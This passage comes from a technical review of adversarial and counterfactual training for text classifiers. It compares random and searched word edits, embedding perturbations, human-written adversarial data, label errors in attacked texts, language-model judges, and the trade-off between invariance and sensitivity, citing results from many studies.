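Ivgi and Berant conclude that random edits match or beat the usual one-off attack while training about ten times faster. The IMDb results fit this conclusion: eight random edits per review beat one searched edit by 6.6 points in less than a seventh of the time. On BoolQ, the conclusion also holds against best-first search, but TextFooler was about as fast as eight random edits and did equally well. On SST-2, random edits had no clear advantage. A nine-word sentence has only about 28 permitted versions, so searching them takes little compute, whereas an IMDb review has around $10^{64}$.

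Random edits also had the advantage of being more numerous. With only one edit per text, they did worse than best-first search on all three tasks, by 1.1 points on SST-2, 4.0 on IMDb and 10.1 on BoolQ. So searching produces a better edit, but on long texts it is so slow that making many random edits is a better use of the time.

Even this doesn't show that an edit has to fool the classifier. If best-first search runs out of tries without success, it returns the edit that gave the true label the lowest probability. The ordinary SST-2 classifier got 91.9% of unedited sentences right, so the attacks overturned a correct prediction on only about 11 sentences in 100. If the training sentences were similar, most of the searched edits in that training set didn't fool the classifier. They still helped, presumably because they raised the loss.

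### Why fooling edits go stale

Continual search did best on every task, probably because whether an edit fools a classifier depends on the classifier and how far its training has progressed. Once the classifier has learned to handle a swap, the edited text stays in the training set but contributes almost nothing, and the classifier may have developed new weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

The two TextFooler conditions on IMDb isolate this effect well because they used the same attack and took nearly the same time. Running the attack once gave 49.0% robust accuracy, and running it continually gave 67.4%.

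Training on a single batch of edits also helped less than continual training against attacks other than the one that produced the edits. After the IMDb classifier was trained on a single batch of TextFooler edits, its robust accuracy rose from 70.2% to 77.5% against TextFooler, but only from 49.9% to 52.5% against best-first search. Against an attack that samples edits at random, it fell from 73.1% to 67.7%. With continual training, it rose to at least 69% against all three.

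*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison on news topics and Yelp reviews. Its low-compute method replaces the words that most affect the loss with randomly drawn near-synonyms, without checking whether the prediction changes. It draws new replacements for each batch. The table shows how often TextFooler succeeded against each classifier after training, so lower is better.

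| Training | AG News | Hours | Yelp | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 0.3 | 90.5% | 0.5 |
| Near-random replacements | 52.4% | 5.6 | 29.8% | 9.1 |
| TextFooler edits, generated once | 56.2% | 45.2 | 95.1% | 56.9 |
| Attack rerun during training | 34.5% | 160.3 | 59.5% | 107.9 |

Training on 179,335 successful TextFooler edits left the Yelp classifier slightly easier to attack. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the edits were too small. Yelp reviews are easy to attack, and 26% of the altered reviews differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% of the altered news stories. If they are right, this counts against minimal edits, because the smallest edits that fool the classifier would be the least useful for training. But they compared only two datasets, and the one-off classifiers were trained for two passes over the data, while the near-random ones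 were trained for twelve. They also stopped the continual run on Yelp before it had converged, which may be why the near-random method did better there.

### Searching when labels are scarce

Park, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, found a clearer benefit from searching. Consistency training penalises a classifier for giving different predictions to a text and an edited version of it. It doesn't need the correct label, so it can also use unlabelled texts.

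Their method chooses a quarter of the words in a text at random and asks a language model for ten plausible replacements for each. It then picks the replacements that should change the prediction most:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x' \in N(x)} D\big[p(\cdot \mid x),\, p(\cdot \mid x')\big]$$

Here $N(x)$ is the set of permitted edits and $D$ measures how far apart two predictions are. The gradient of $D$ can't guide the search directly, because $D$ is at its minimum of zero when $x' = x$, so its gradient there is also zero. Park and colleagues avoid this by first exaggerating the original prediction, which gives a nonzero gradient that can guide the search. For news topics, they square each probability and rescale, so that 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31.

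To see whether the search mattered, they changed only how they chose among the ten replacements. The columns give ordinary accuracy with 10 or 2,500 labelled texts per class, averaged over five runs.

| Choice of replacement | AG News, 10 | AG News, 2,500 | Yahoo!, 10 | Yahoo!, 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, labelled texts only | 79.4% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 73.9% |
| Uniformly at random | 83.8% | 91.8% | 63.2% | 73.8% |
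| At random, favouring probable words | 84.8% | 91.8% | 63.5% | 73.8% |
| Most probable word | 83.2% | 91.9% | 63.7% | 73.7% |
| Largest expected change in prediction | 86.2% | 92.3% | 65.3% | 74.1% |

With ten labels per class, searching for edits beat the best alternative by 1.4 points on AG News and 1.6 on Yahoo!. With 2,500, the gaps shrank to 0.4 and 0.3. Even with ten labels per class, unlabelled texts with uniformly random edits provided about two thirds of the improvement over ordinary training.

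These results look like a contradiction of Ivgi and Berant's, but I think most of it disappears on inspection.

Park and colleagues regenerated their edits as the classifier changed, and when Ivgi and Berant did the same, searched edits also beat random ones. Park and colleagues compared one searched edit with one random edit, while the random edits that did so well on IMDb in Ivgi and Berant's study outnumbered the searched ones by eight or twelve to one. Park and colleagues also measured ordinary accuracy, which barely varied in Ivgi and Berant's study. On IMDb it was 93.8% with eight random edits, 93.7% with one-off search and 94.2% with continual search.

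Neither study measured robust accuracy after training on fresh random edits at every step, chosen without using the classifier. Ivgi and Berant's continual random condition is instead a compute-heavy search, because it keeps the most damaging of 1,000 samples.

In *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always*, Wang (2022) tested random synonym replacement, insertion, swapping and deletion on text matching in Chinese and English, and found that these edits do not generally help and that their effect depends on the task.

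### Perturbing word embeddings

Embedding-space adversarial training alters the numbers that represent each word inside the classifier and leaves the words alone. This brings back the convenience of images, since the attack can follow the gradient in small steps. For a small alteration $\delta$ to the embeddings $e$,

$$L(e + \delta) \approx L(e) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad \delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

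where $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $\epsilon$, the radius, is the most that any one number may change. If $g = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, then $\delta = (0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$ and the loss rises by about 0.08. Random signs would raise it by zero on average.

The radius limits the size of the change, replacing the requirement that the edit be minimal. But the altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any words, so there is no edited text for a reader to label. One has to assume from the small radius that the true label is unchanged.

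Ivgi and Berant tested one such method, FreeLB. On IMDb, it reached 62.5% robust accuracy in 1.8 times the ordinary training time, which was more accurate than any of their random or one-off methods. On BoolQ, it reached only 55.8%, which was lower than the accuracy from training with four random edits per text.

The radius needs careful tuning. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, applied the method to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model by training only a small number of parameters. With about 1,000 training examples from Banking77, a set of banking queries, ordinary training gave 66.4% accuracy. A radius of 0.0001 raised this to 72.9%, but a radius of 0.001 lowered it to 63.0% and a radius of 0.01 lowered it to 4.4%. The gain also depended on the amount of data, and was 0.2 points with the full training set.

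Cohen and colleagues also compared gradient-guided alterations with random noise. A model trained on 500 question-answering examples, with or without random noise, answered 55.0% of test questions exactly right. Training with gradient-guided alterations raised this to 57.8%. So searching for alterations helped here too, again with little training data.

Embedding-space training did not help with typing errors. Deleting the "a" from "card" leaves "crd", which is split into "c" and "rd", and the embeddings of these fragments lie far outside the training radius. On a word-relation task with deleted letters, accuracy was 60.7% after ordinary training and 60.8% after embedding-space training. Training that also included real one-character edits, selected with the gradient, raised it to 65.1%. Cohen and colleagues did not try random one-character edits in that test, so the improvement may come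 from training on any such edits rather than from selecting the worst ones.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests larger language models as classifiers of IMDb reviews. The attack appends ten tokens, chosen using the gradient, to a review. One defence trains on a pool of texts produced by this attack. It adds new texts each round and favours those that are recent or have a high loss, which partly deals with staleness. The other defences alter embeddings or the model's internal representations at a later layer. He and colleagues call the embedding method CAT, but it is unrelated to Luu and Inoue's CAT. The table gives attack success rates and the computation per training step in trillions of operations.

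| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Pool of attacked texts | 58% (3,750) | 35% (331) | 19% (162) |
| Altered embeddings | 8% (185) | 35% (76) | 19% (32) |
| Altered internal representations | 2% (167) | 10% (66) | 14% (29) |

On reviews, training without any edited text worked at least as well as training on real attacks and took a fraction of the computation. The ranking reversed on PasswordMatch, an artificial task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens. The attack succeeded there 4% of the time against Pythia trained on attacked texts and 88% of the time against Pythia trained on altered internal representations. Ten extra tokens are a large change to such a short input, and training on small internal alterations probably doesn't prepare a model for it. The pool method also had the advantage of training on the same attack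 used in the test. Each test covered only 100 texts.

### Examples people write to defeat a model

People can also write new texts that a model gets wrong. These aren't minimal edits, since there is often no original text to edit. The best-known collection is Adversarial NLI, which Yixin Nie and colleagues published in 2020. Over three rounds, workers wrote inference examples to fool a model, and the researchers trained a stronger model on the results for the next round. Training on more rounds improved performance on such examples, and mixing them with ordinary data also improved it on ordinary tests.

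These examples are partly specific to the model the workers were trying to beat. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that RoBERTa, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on those rounds after conventional training. It also reports that such data tends to hurt the target more than other models.

The most direct test of whether fooling the model matters comes from question answering. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either with no model present or with a bonus for each question that a model got wrong. They built three training sets of equal size from the same passages: questions that had fooled BERT, a random sample of all questions from the workers offered the bonus, and questions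 written with no model present. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set. The last column shows results on an earlier test set that people had written to fool BERT.

| Training questions | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Written to defeat BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 60.0% | 46.5% | 37.0% | 30.2% |
| Random selection, same workers | 65.4% | 50.7% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
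| Ordinary | 66.4% | 52.0% | 47.0% | 20.0% |

When people tried to fool a model, they wrote different questions, and training on those questions improved results on other adversarial questions. Keeping only the successful attempts gave no further improvement there and made results worse elsewhere. One reason may be that the selection narrows the data. In the held-out data, 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 103 of the randomly selected questions and 148 of the ordinary ones. Selecting questions the model got wrong also raises the share with wrong recorded answers, because a correct answer from the model is marked as an error when the recorded answer is wrong.

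Adversarial writing did better in a longer experiment. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, collected inference examples based on ten paragraphs over 20 rounds. Workers wrote with no model, against a fixed model, or against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Examples written without a model gave the best results for the first four rounds, but those results then levelled off. By the end, training on examples written against the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy on an expert-written test set, with 26% fewer errors than training on examples written without a model.

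Wallace and colleagues kept examples whether or not they fooled the model. Workers fooled the fixed model at a steady rate but fooled the updated model less and less often, so the set written against the fixed model probably contained more examples that succeeded. That set was still less useful than the one written against the updated model. The examples written against the updated model were more varied, with 25,600 distinct word pairs compared with 23,300 in an equal number of ordinary examples, and their labels were harder to guess from the hypothesis alone. They also cost about twice as much each. On HANS and MNLI, which use other premises, all the training sets gave similar results.

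For question answering, *Models in the Loop* (2021) reports that training on adversarially written questions improved results on other kinds of text, with a slight loss on standard tests that more data or mixing in ordinary questions might remove. This conflicts with the randomized study on whether the benefits carry over to new text. It doesn't support the narrower claim that each training example must have fooled the model, because it compares ways of collecting questions and doesn't compare questions that fooled the model with those that failed to.

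## Who decides the label of an edited text

CAT and iFlip both accept an edit when it changes the classifier's prediction, but they interpret the change differently. CAT treats it as an error and trains on the edited text with its original label. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) count the change as a success and use iFlip's edits in the same way as human revisions, which carry a new label. iFlip's edits almost certainly get the new label too, because training on them raised accuracy on human-revised film reviews from 50% to as much as 91%, which would have been very unlikely with the original labels.

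A change in the classifier's prediction can't show whether an edited text should keep its original label. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that labelled the sentence "the acting is amateurish" as negative. One attack misspelled the last word and another replaced it, and both changed the prediction to positive.

| Edited sentence | Prediction | True label | Original label (CAT) | New label (iFlip) |
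|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the acting is amateirish" | Positive, 82% | Negative | Right | Wrong |
| "the acting is enthusiastic" | Positive, 62% | Positive | Wrong | Right |

Confidence doesn't help either, since the classifier was surer of its answer on the misspelling, where it was wrong.

Each method therefore depends on a second safeguard. CAT's dictionary of positive and negative words should block "enthusiastic", and iFlip prompts a language model to change the label, which a misspelling wouldn't do. Neither method has people check the labels before training.

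### How often attacks keep the true label

Three groups asked people to judge texts that had fooled a classifier, to test whether the attacks had preserved the true label. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had 43 crowdworkers attack a film-review classifier by swapping single words. The workers were told to preserve the meaning and saw the classifier's prediction after each swap. Asthana and colleagues ran twelve automatic attacks and had five people rate each of 5,581 altered texts. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people altered and unaltered reviews of up to 50 words.

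| Year | Texts | Altered by | Original label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | IMDb reviews | Crowdworkers | 58% |
| 2021 | IMDb reviews | Four automatic attacks | 82% to 93% |
| 2022 | Three sentiment datasets | Twelve automatic attacks | 48% to 52% |
| 2022 | Three sets of abusive comments | Twelve automatic attacks | 81% |
| 2023 | Short reviews | Nine automatic attacks | 72% |
| 2023 | Short reviews | Nobody | 89% |

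Abusive comments probably kept their label more often because a comment with several insults is still abusive after one is removed, while the sentiment of a short sentence can depend on a single word. Asthana and colleagues also scored strictly, counting a label as lost if the middle rating was neutral.

In the 2023 study, readers disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks don't explain every mismatch. If readers make mistakes equally often on altered reviews, a share $q$ of changed labels gives an agreement rate of

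$$0.888\,(1-q) + 0.112\,q = 0.719$$

and $q$ comes to about 22%. The same correction gives 4% for TextFooler and 43% for BAE, the attack that Luu and Inoue modified for CAT. Their dictionary rule presumably lowers that figure, but they didn't measure by how much. BAE did much better in the 2021 study, where 82% of its successful edits kept the sentiment. Those were full IMDb reviews, in which any one word matters less.

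Selecting only the edits that change the prediction increases the share of wrong labels. The crowdworkers' edits kept the sentiment 90% of the time when they failed to fool the classifier, but only 58% of the time when they succeeded. Sentiment had changed in roughly 44 (26%) of all 170 edited reviews, compared with 42% of the 83 that flipped the prediction. Mozes and colleagues found the same pattern for BAE (97% of failed edits kept the sentiment, compared with 82% of successful ones) and for an attack based on a genetic algorithm (98% and 86%). This pattern is expected, because a classifier that is right 94% of the time usually changes its prediction when the sentiment changes. Requiring every edit to flip the prediction therefore fills the training set with high-loss texts, but some of them have a high loss because their labels are wrong, which the argument from loss does not account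 for.

All the attacks in these studies date from 2021 or earlier, and the classifiers they targeted are of the same generation. The figures describe the methods used in most of the adversarial training literature, but newer language models may make more careful edits.

### Wrong labels in the training set

Suppose a training set has 10,000 original texts and 2,000 successful attacks, the same ratio as in Yoo and Qi's training loop. If 22% of the attacks changed the true label, 440 texts, or 3.7% of the set, have the wrong label. CAT uses about as many edits as originals, so the same rate would make 11% of its labels wrong. At BAE's rate of 43%, more than a fifth would be wrong.

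Even 3.7% may understate the harm, because texts with a high loss have more influence on training. If the classifier gives the training label a probability of 0.98 on ordinary texts and 0.30 on attacked ones, the 440 wrong labels account for about 19% of the total influence at the start. Many of them move the classifier away from a correct answer.

Giving every edit the new label would be far worse here, since it would mislabel the other 78%. At the rates Asthana and colleagues found for sentiment, choosing between the old and new labels at random would be about as accurate as either rule.

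### Language models as judges

Researchers can ask one language model to write edits that change a text's label, and a second to judge whether the label changed. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues tested how far such judges agree with people. Five language models rewrote film reviews, news stories and inference examples, using two prompting methods. Fifteen models judged the results, and 90 native English speakers labelled samples of 45 texts for each combination of rewriting model, method and task.

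According to the readers, the rewriting changed a review's sentiment only 58% of the time on average (range 42% to 73%). It changed a news story's topic 75% of the time and the relation between two inference sentences every time. The table compares two judges with the readers on texts that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote with one of the two methods. The fine-tuned BERT had trained on ordinary examples of each task.

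| Task | Label changed, according to readers | According to Qwen2.5-72B | According to fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 28 of 45 | 38 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| News topics | 36 of 45 | 28 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
| Inference | 45 of 45 | 32 of 45 | 27 of 45 |

Most judges counted too many label changes in the sentiment task and too few in the other tasks. Even the best judge differed from the readers by 22.78 percentage points on average. The true disagreement may be larger, because a judge can match the readers' total while picking different texts.

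CAT and iFlip both rely on a classifier like BERT, fine-tuned on the task, to decide whether an edit has worked, so BERT's result on news is especially relevant to them. BERT scored 95% on ordinary news stories, higher than any of the large language models, but it detected fewer than half of the topic changes that readers saw.

Wang and colleagues also compared types of judge by dividing the number of times each type came closest to the readers by the number of times it came furthest away. This ratio was 2.17 for models unrelated to the writer and not fine-tuned on the task, and 0.54 for fine-tuned models. This is a reason to choose an unrelated judge, but a gap of 23 points is unacceptable however well the judge ranks against others.

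The readers' labels are also open to doubt. Agreement between readers was moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it is odd that they found a changed label in every inference example. The paper suggests that readers may have relied on inserted keywords. The number of readings is also puzzling, because 90 people with 15 texts each make 1,350 readings, or one per text across both methods, but the paper reports at least two per text.

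Some edited texts have no good label. In one case, a model edited a baseball report to make it business news, so that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters" and his team ended a losing streak in the stock market. A judge model first labeled the result sport, then changed the label to business. Such texts are best left out of the training data.

Wang and colleagues then trained BERT on 500 original texts and their rewritten versions, changing only which judge supplied the labels, and tested it on edits that people had labelled. With inference examples from Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy ranged from 24.9% to 44.0% depending on the judge, compared with 28.9% without any edits, so the labels alone could make the same edits helpful or harmful. On edited news stories, training with any of the 35 combinations of writer and judge gave worse results than training on the 500 originals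 alone. A judge's agreement with readers was only loosely correlated with better training results (0.41 for news and weaker for the other tasks).

### What happened when iFlip's edits became training data

iFlip begins by giving a language model a text, its predicted label and a target label, and asking for a minimal change. If the classifier under study then predicts the target label, the process stops. Otherwise the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to five times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of words that mattered to its prediction, or a written critique.

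Stopping once the prediction flips makes a large difference. In one test on film reviews, continuing to revise after a flip lowered the share of changed predictions from 96.4% to 67.7%, because later versions undid earlier flips. The accuracy of the feedback mattered less. On SNLI premises, using a list of random words as feedback led to flips 67.2% of the time, slightly more often than any genuine feedback.

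Repeated attempts against one classifier make it more likely that the loop will accept a rewrite that leaves the true label unchanged. If each such rewrite independently has a 10% chance of flipping the classifier's prediction, the chance that at least one of six does so is 47%. The loop would then stop and record that rewrite as a success.

A test with a second classifier suggests that some edits change a classifier's prediction without changing the text's true label. Wang and colleagues took news stories that iFlip had edited against BERT and gave them to RoBERTa. In one set-up, the edits changed BERT's prediction 80.2% of the time and RoBERTa's only 53.6%. Edits from a simpler method that makes a single attempt changed BERT's prediction 51.0% of the time and RoBERTa's 56.0%. iFlip's 29-point lead on BERT therefore disappeared on RoBERTa, which it had not searched against. When a larger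 language model wrote the edits, more of them worked on both classifiers. In one case, they changed BERT's prediction 90.0% of the time and RoBERTa's 78.2%. A real change of topic should change both predictions, so many of the edits that changed only BERT's had probably just fooled it.

The next table shows accuracy after training on originals alone or on originals and edits. The iFlip ranges cover six kinds of feedback, with OLMo2-7B writing the edits. The SNLI columns are for edits to the premise.

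| Edits added | IMDb, ordinary | IMDb, human-revised | AG News | SNLI, ordinary | SNLI, human-revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 50.1% | 66.9% | 40.9% | 33.4% |
| Human | 92.7% | 91.3% | – | 42.3% | 50.9% |
| iFlip | 87.9–93.1% | 71.1–90.9% | 77.9–81.8% | 37.4–40.4% | 27.0–33.0% |

On film reviews, the best iFlip edits were about as useful as human ones. The edits also enlarged the training set, which may explain part of the gain on reviews and news. The gain on news didn't extend to every source. Accuracy rose on newsgroup posts but fell on BBC stories, from 62.8% to between 42.5% and 48.6%.

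On SNLI, every version of iFlip's premise edits made the classifier less accurate than no edits at all, on both tests. Human edits to premises raised accuracy on revised pairs by more than 17 points, so editing premises can't itself be the problem. When Llama3.3-70B, which is ten times the size of OLMo2-7B, wrote the edits instead, accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell further, to between 33.3% and 37.1%. iFlip's edits to the hypothesis did somewhat better, but the best OLMo2-7B version reached only 44.1% on ordinary pairs, compared with 58.4% with human edits.

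In one example from this task, iFlip rejected a correct edit because the classifier mislabeled it. The original premise describes a small girl pushing a pink scooter over grass, the hypothesis is "The girl is outside," and the target label was contradiction. The language model's first edit put the girl "inside playing with a pink scooter", which is correct and fairly small. The classifier labeled the pair neutral, so iFlip kept revising. Three rounds later the girl was "indoors riding a pink scooter", and the classifier predicted entailment.

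It is uncertain whether such failures explain the poor training results. The classifier changed its prediction on only about 56% to 66% of the premises that OLMo2-7B edited, so edits that did not flip the prediction may also have made the data worse.

### Small edits and reliable flips

iFlip raises the flip rate partly by changing more of the text. The figures below are for news stories that Qwen3-32B rewrote with four methods. Similarity is the cosine measure.

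| Method | Prediction changed | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, plain request | 16.4% | 0.864 |
| One attempt, with a list of important words | 36.4% | 0.697 |
| iFlip, written critique | 73.2% | 0.536 |
| iFlip, all feedback combined | 97.5% | 0.465 |

Across all tasks, the loss of similarity was smaller. Flip rates rose by 78.8% on average relative to the other methods, while similarity fell by about 5%. But individual texts could change a lot. One SNLI premise described a ballerina on her toes in 22 words. After five rounds it was 74 words long and included a beach and a city skyline, but the prediction still hadn't changed.

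As a text is edited step by step towards another label, the classifier and human readers switch to that label at different points. A minimal flip stops as soon as the classifier switches, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train on the new label, because that label is right only if readers have switched by then. Editing further would make the new label more likely to be right, but would also make the edit larger. CAT has the reverse problem, because its edits must stop before readers switch.

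*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports how well TextFooler's edits preserved meaning, and what happens when an attack must stay closer to the original. People rated whether the original edits preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, below the paper's passing score of 4. One edit changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". An edit can change the meaning without changing the label, so these ratings are weaker evidence about label errors than the studies in which readers judged sentiment or abuse.

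They then built a stricter version of TextFooler, which required much closer synonyms, nearly identical sentence embeddings and no new grammatical errors. The average ratings rose to about 4, but the attack rarely worked any more.

| Dataset | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
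| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 examples and the stricter version produced 825. Adding the TextFooler examples to the training data slightly lowered ordinary accuracy, and adding the stricter version's examples slightly raised it. Neither set significantly changed the classifier's resistance to the two attacks. Cleaner examples were therefore not enough to make it robust, but there were only about a ninth as many of them, so the comparison is hardly a fair test of their quality.

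Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of altered words and whether readers kept the original label. This weakens the argument that large edits are riskier because each swap adds another chance of changing the label. Which word changes seems to matter more than how many, as the "enthusiastic" example shows. But they used short texts, chosen to cover all edit sizes evenly, so the result may not hold for long reviews.

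### Getting better labels

The easiest remedy is to check the edited text's label with a second model that played no part in producing the edit. RoBERTa's predictions on edits made against BERT show how many doubtful flips this check can catch. It can't catch mistakes that both models share, and it discards correct edits that the second model mislabels. On SNLI, the judge models in *Truth or Twist?* missed many of the label changes that human readers saw, so the check could remove a good part of the useful data.

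Training a judge on a small set of human labels can make it better suited to labelling edits. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar and colleagues had people label a tenth of the edits and trained a model on them. The model reads the original and edited texts together and predicts the label of the edit, so it can learn which kinds of change affect the label. It then labelled the remaining edits. Classifiers trained on this mix of labels did about as well as those trained on edits labelled entirely by people, both for sentiment and for recognizing paraphrased questions.

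A stricter option is to reject any edit that fails one of several checks. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* applies this to reviews that judge several things, such as a laptop's battery and screen. An edit should reverse the opinion of one aspect and leave the others alone. The method, CAVE-ABSA, finds the phrase that expresses the opinion, rewrites it and repairs the grammar. It then checks each aspect's label, similarity to the original, edit size, fluency and contradictions. The contradiction check is meant to catch edits like "the trackpad is poor and smooth", which contains a negative word but has no clear label.

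| Edits added to training | Accuracy on edited pairs | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 87.2% |
| Opposite words from a dictionary | 64.1% | 86.8% |
| Language model rewrites without the full checks | 68.7% | 87.6% |
| CAVE-ABSA | 74.6% | 88.4% |

The increase from 68.7% to 74.6% is the best sign that validation helps, but CAVE-ABSA also rewrites and repairs the text differently, so the checks may not account for all of the gain. Tests that removed one component at a time measured only the quality of the edits. Without the contradiction check, the share of accepted edits that contained a contradiction rose from 4.6% to 13.8%. Without the check on other aspects, the share of those aspects that kept their sentiment fell from 91.1% to 69.6%. Since the checks are models too, they can make the same mistakes as the classifier they are meant to improve.

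Having people check labels is fairly cheap, because reading an edit takes much less time than writing one. Mozes and colleagues paid £1.50 for ratings of 30 texts, or five pence each. At that price, three ratings for each of CAT's roughly 1,200 edits per task would cost about £180, before platform fees. People can't check every edit when adversarial training produces new ones at each step, but its designers can still have a sample labelled by hand. If 28 of 100 sampled edits have the wrong label, the true error rate is probably between 19% and 37%. That estimate is precise enough to show that the attack needs tighter rules before anyone trains on its output.

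## Whether training on fooling edits makes a classifier miss real changes

Even if every fooling edit keeps its true label, training on such edits rewards a classifier for keeping its answer when words change. It may then keep its answer even when a new word reverses the meaning. A classifier that learns to call "spotless performance" positive has gained little if it now calls "terrible performance" positive too. Training against what Chen and colleagues call fickle errors, where a classifier wrongly changes its answer, may therefore produce obstinate errors, where it wrongly keeps its answer.

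The worry comes from research on images. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that they could change what almost any image showed without changing a network's internal activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported that classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes were more likely than undefended ones to miss changes in what an image showed, a result that Tramèr and colleagues later explained.

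### Why no distance is safe

Robustness training teaches a classifier to give the same label to an input $x$ and every edit of it up to size $\varepsilon$. The smallest edit that changes the label people give has size $\varepsilon^*$. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^*$, the training labels are right, but harmless edits larger than $\varepsilon$ can still fool the classifier. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*$, some edits within the range change the true label, and training teaches the classifier the wrong label for all of them.

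One radius could work for $x$ only if every harmless edit were closer to it than every label-changing edit. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance $d$ aligned with human judgement when this holds for all inputs:

$$O(x_1) = O(x),\; O(x_2) \neq O(x) \;\Rightarrow\; d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2)$$

Constructing an aligned distance is provably as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label a new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

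The share of words changed is clearly not aligned with the true label. Changing "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Flawless acting by the performer" replaces three of the five words, a distance of 0.6, but the sentence is still praise. Changing it to "Terrible performance by the actor" reverses the sentiment at a distance of only 0.2. Any radius around the original that is large enough to include the paraphrase therefore also includes the negative version.

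Word-substitution methods allow only near-synonyms, so they should never add "terrible" to the training set with a positive label. This makes the argument weaker for text than for images, but it still applies. Synonym lists contain mistakes, and a classifier trained on thousands of harmless swaps might learn a cruder rule than the one in the list, such as giving less weight to any single word.

### The trade-off in images

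Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered images so that people would read a different digit, in one case turning a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and had 40 people label the results. When each pixel could shift by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, their automatic attack changed the human label on 21 of 100 images. An undefended network gave the new label to a third of those 21 images, while a network trained to resist shifts of the same size gave it to none.

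Another network came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test images, no shift of up to 0.4 per pixel could change its prediction from the original label. On 100 images altered automatically within that limit, it predicted the original label 96% of the time and the label people gave 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it predicted the label people gave only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but for many of the altered images it guaranteed a label that people no longer gave.

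Ordinary test accuracy didn't reveal the problem, because MNIST contains clean digits and almost nothing halfway between a 3 and a 5. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits as well brought the robust networks closer to human judgement, though those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) repeated part of this work using the hand-altered images. Adversarial training raised their network's accuracy on fooling images from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its accuracy on label-changing images from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds together gave 79.0% on fooling images and 71.0% on label-changing images. Adding the label-changing images only after adversarial training had finished gave 52.1% and 67.0%, so it seems better to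 mix them from the start. The labels had to come from people, because training an undefended network on labels assigned by the algorithm that made the images lowered its accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

### Synonym training and antonym tests

To test for the same trade-off in text, Chen and colleagues used SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), a strong defence against synonym swaps. SAFER randomly replaces words in the classifier's training texts with words of similar meaning. To label a new text, it classifies many randomly altered copies and takes the most common answer.

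If the vote is lopsided enough, SAFER can guarantee that no combination of listed synonyms would change the result. The condition is

$$g(y) - g(y_B) - 2q > 0$$

where $g(y)$ is the correct label's share of the vote, $g(y_B)$ is the runner-up's share, and $q$ is the most that synonym swaps could shift any share. Suppose the vote is 95% to 5% and two words in the text have synonyms. Suppose also that each word shares at least 80% of its random replacements with each of its synonyms. Then $q = 1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, and $0.95 - 0.05 - 0.72 = 0.18$, so the label is safe. With three such words $q$ is 0.49, the left side is about $-0.08$, and the guarantee fails.

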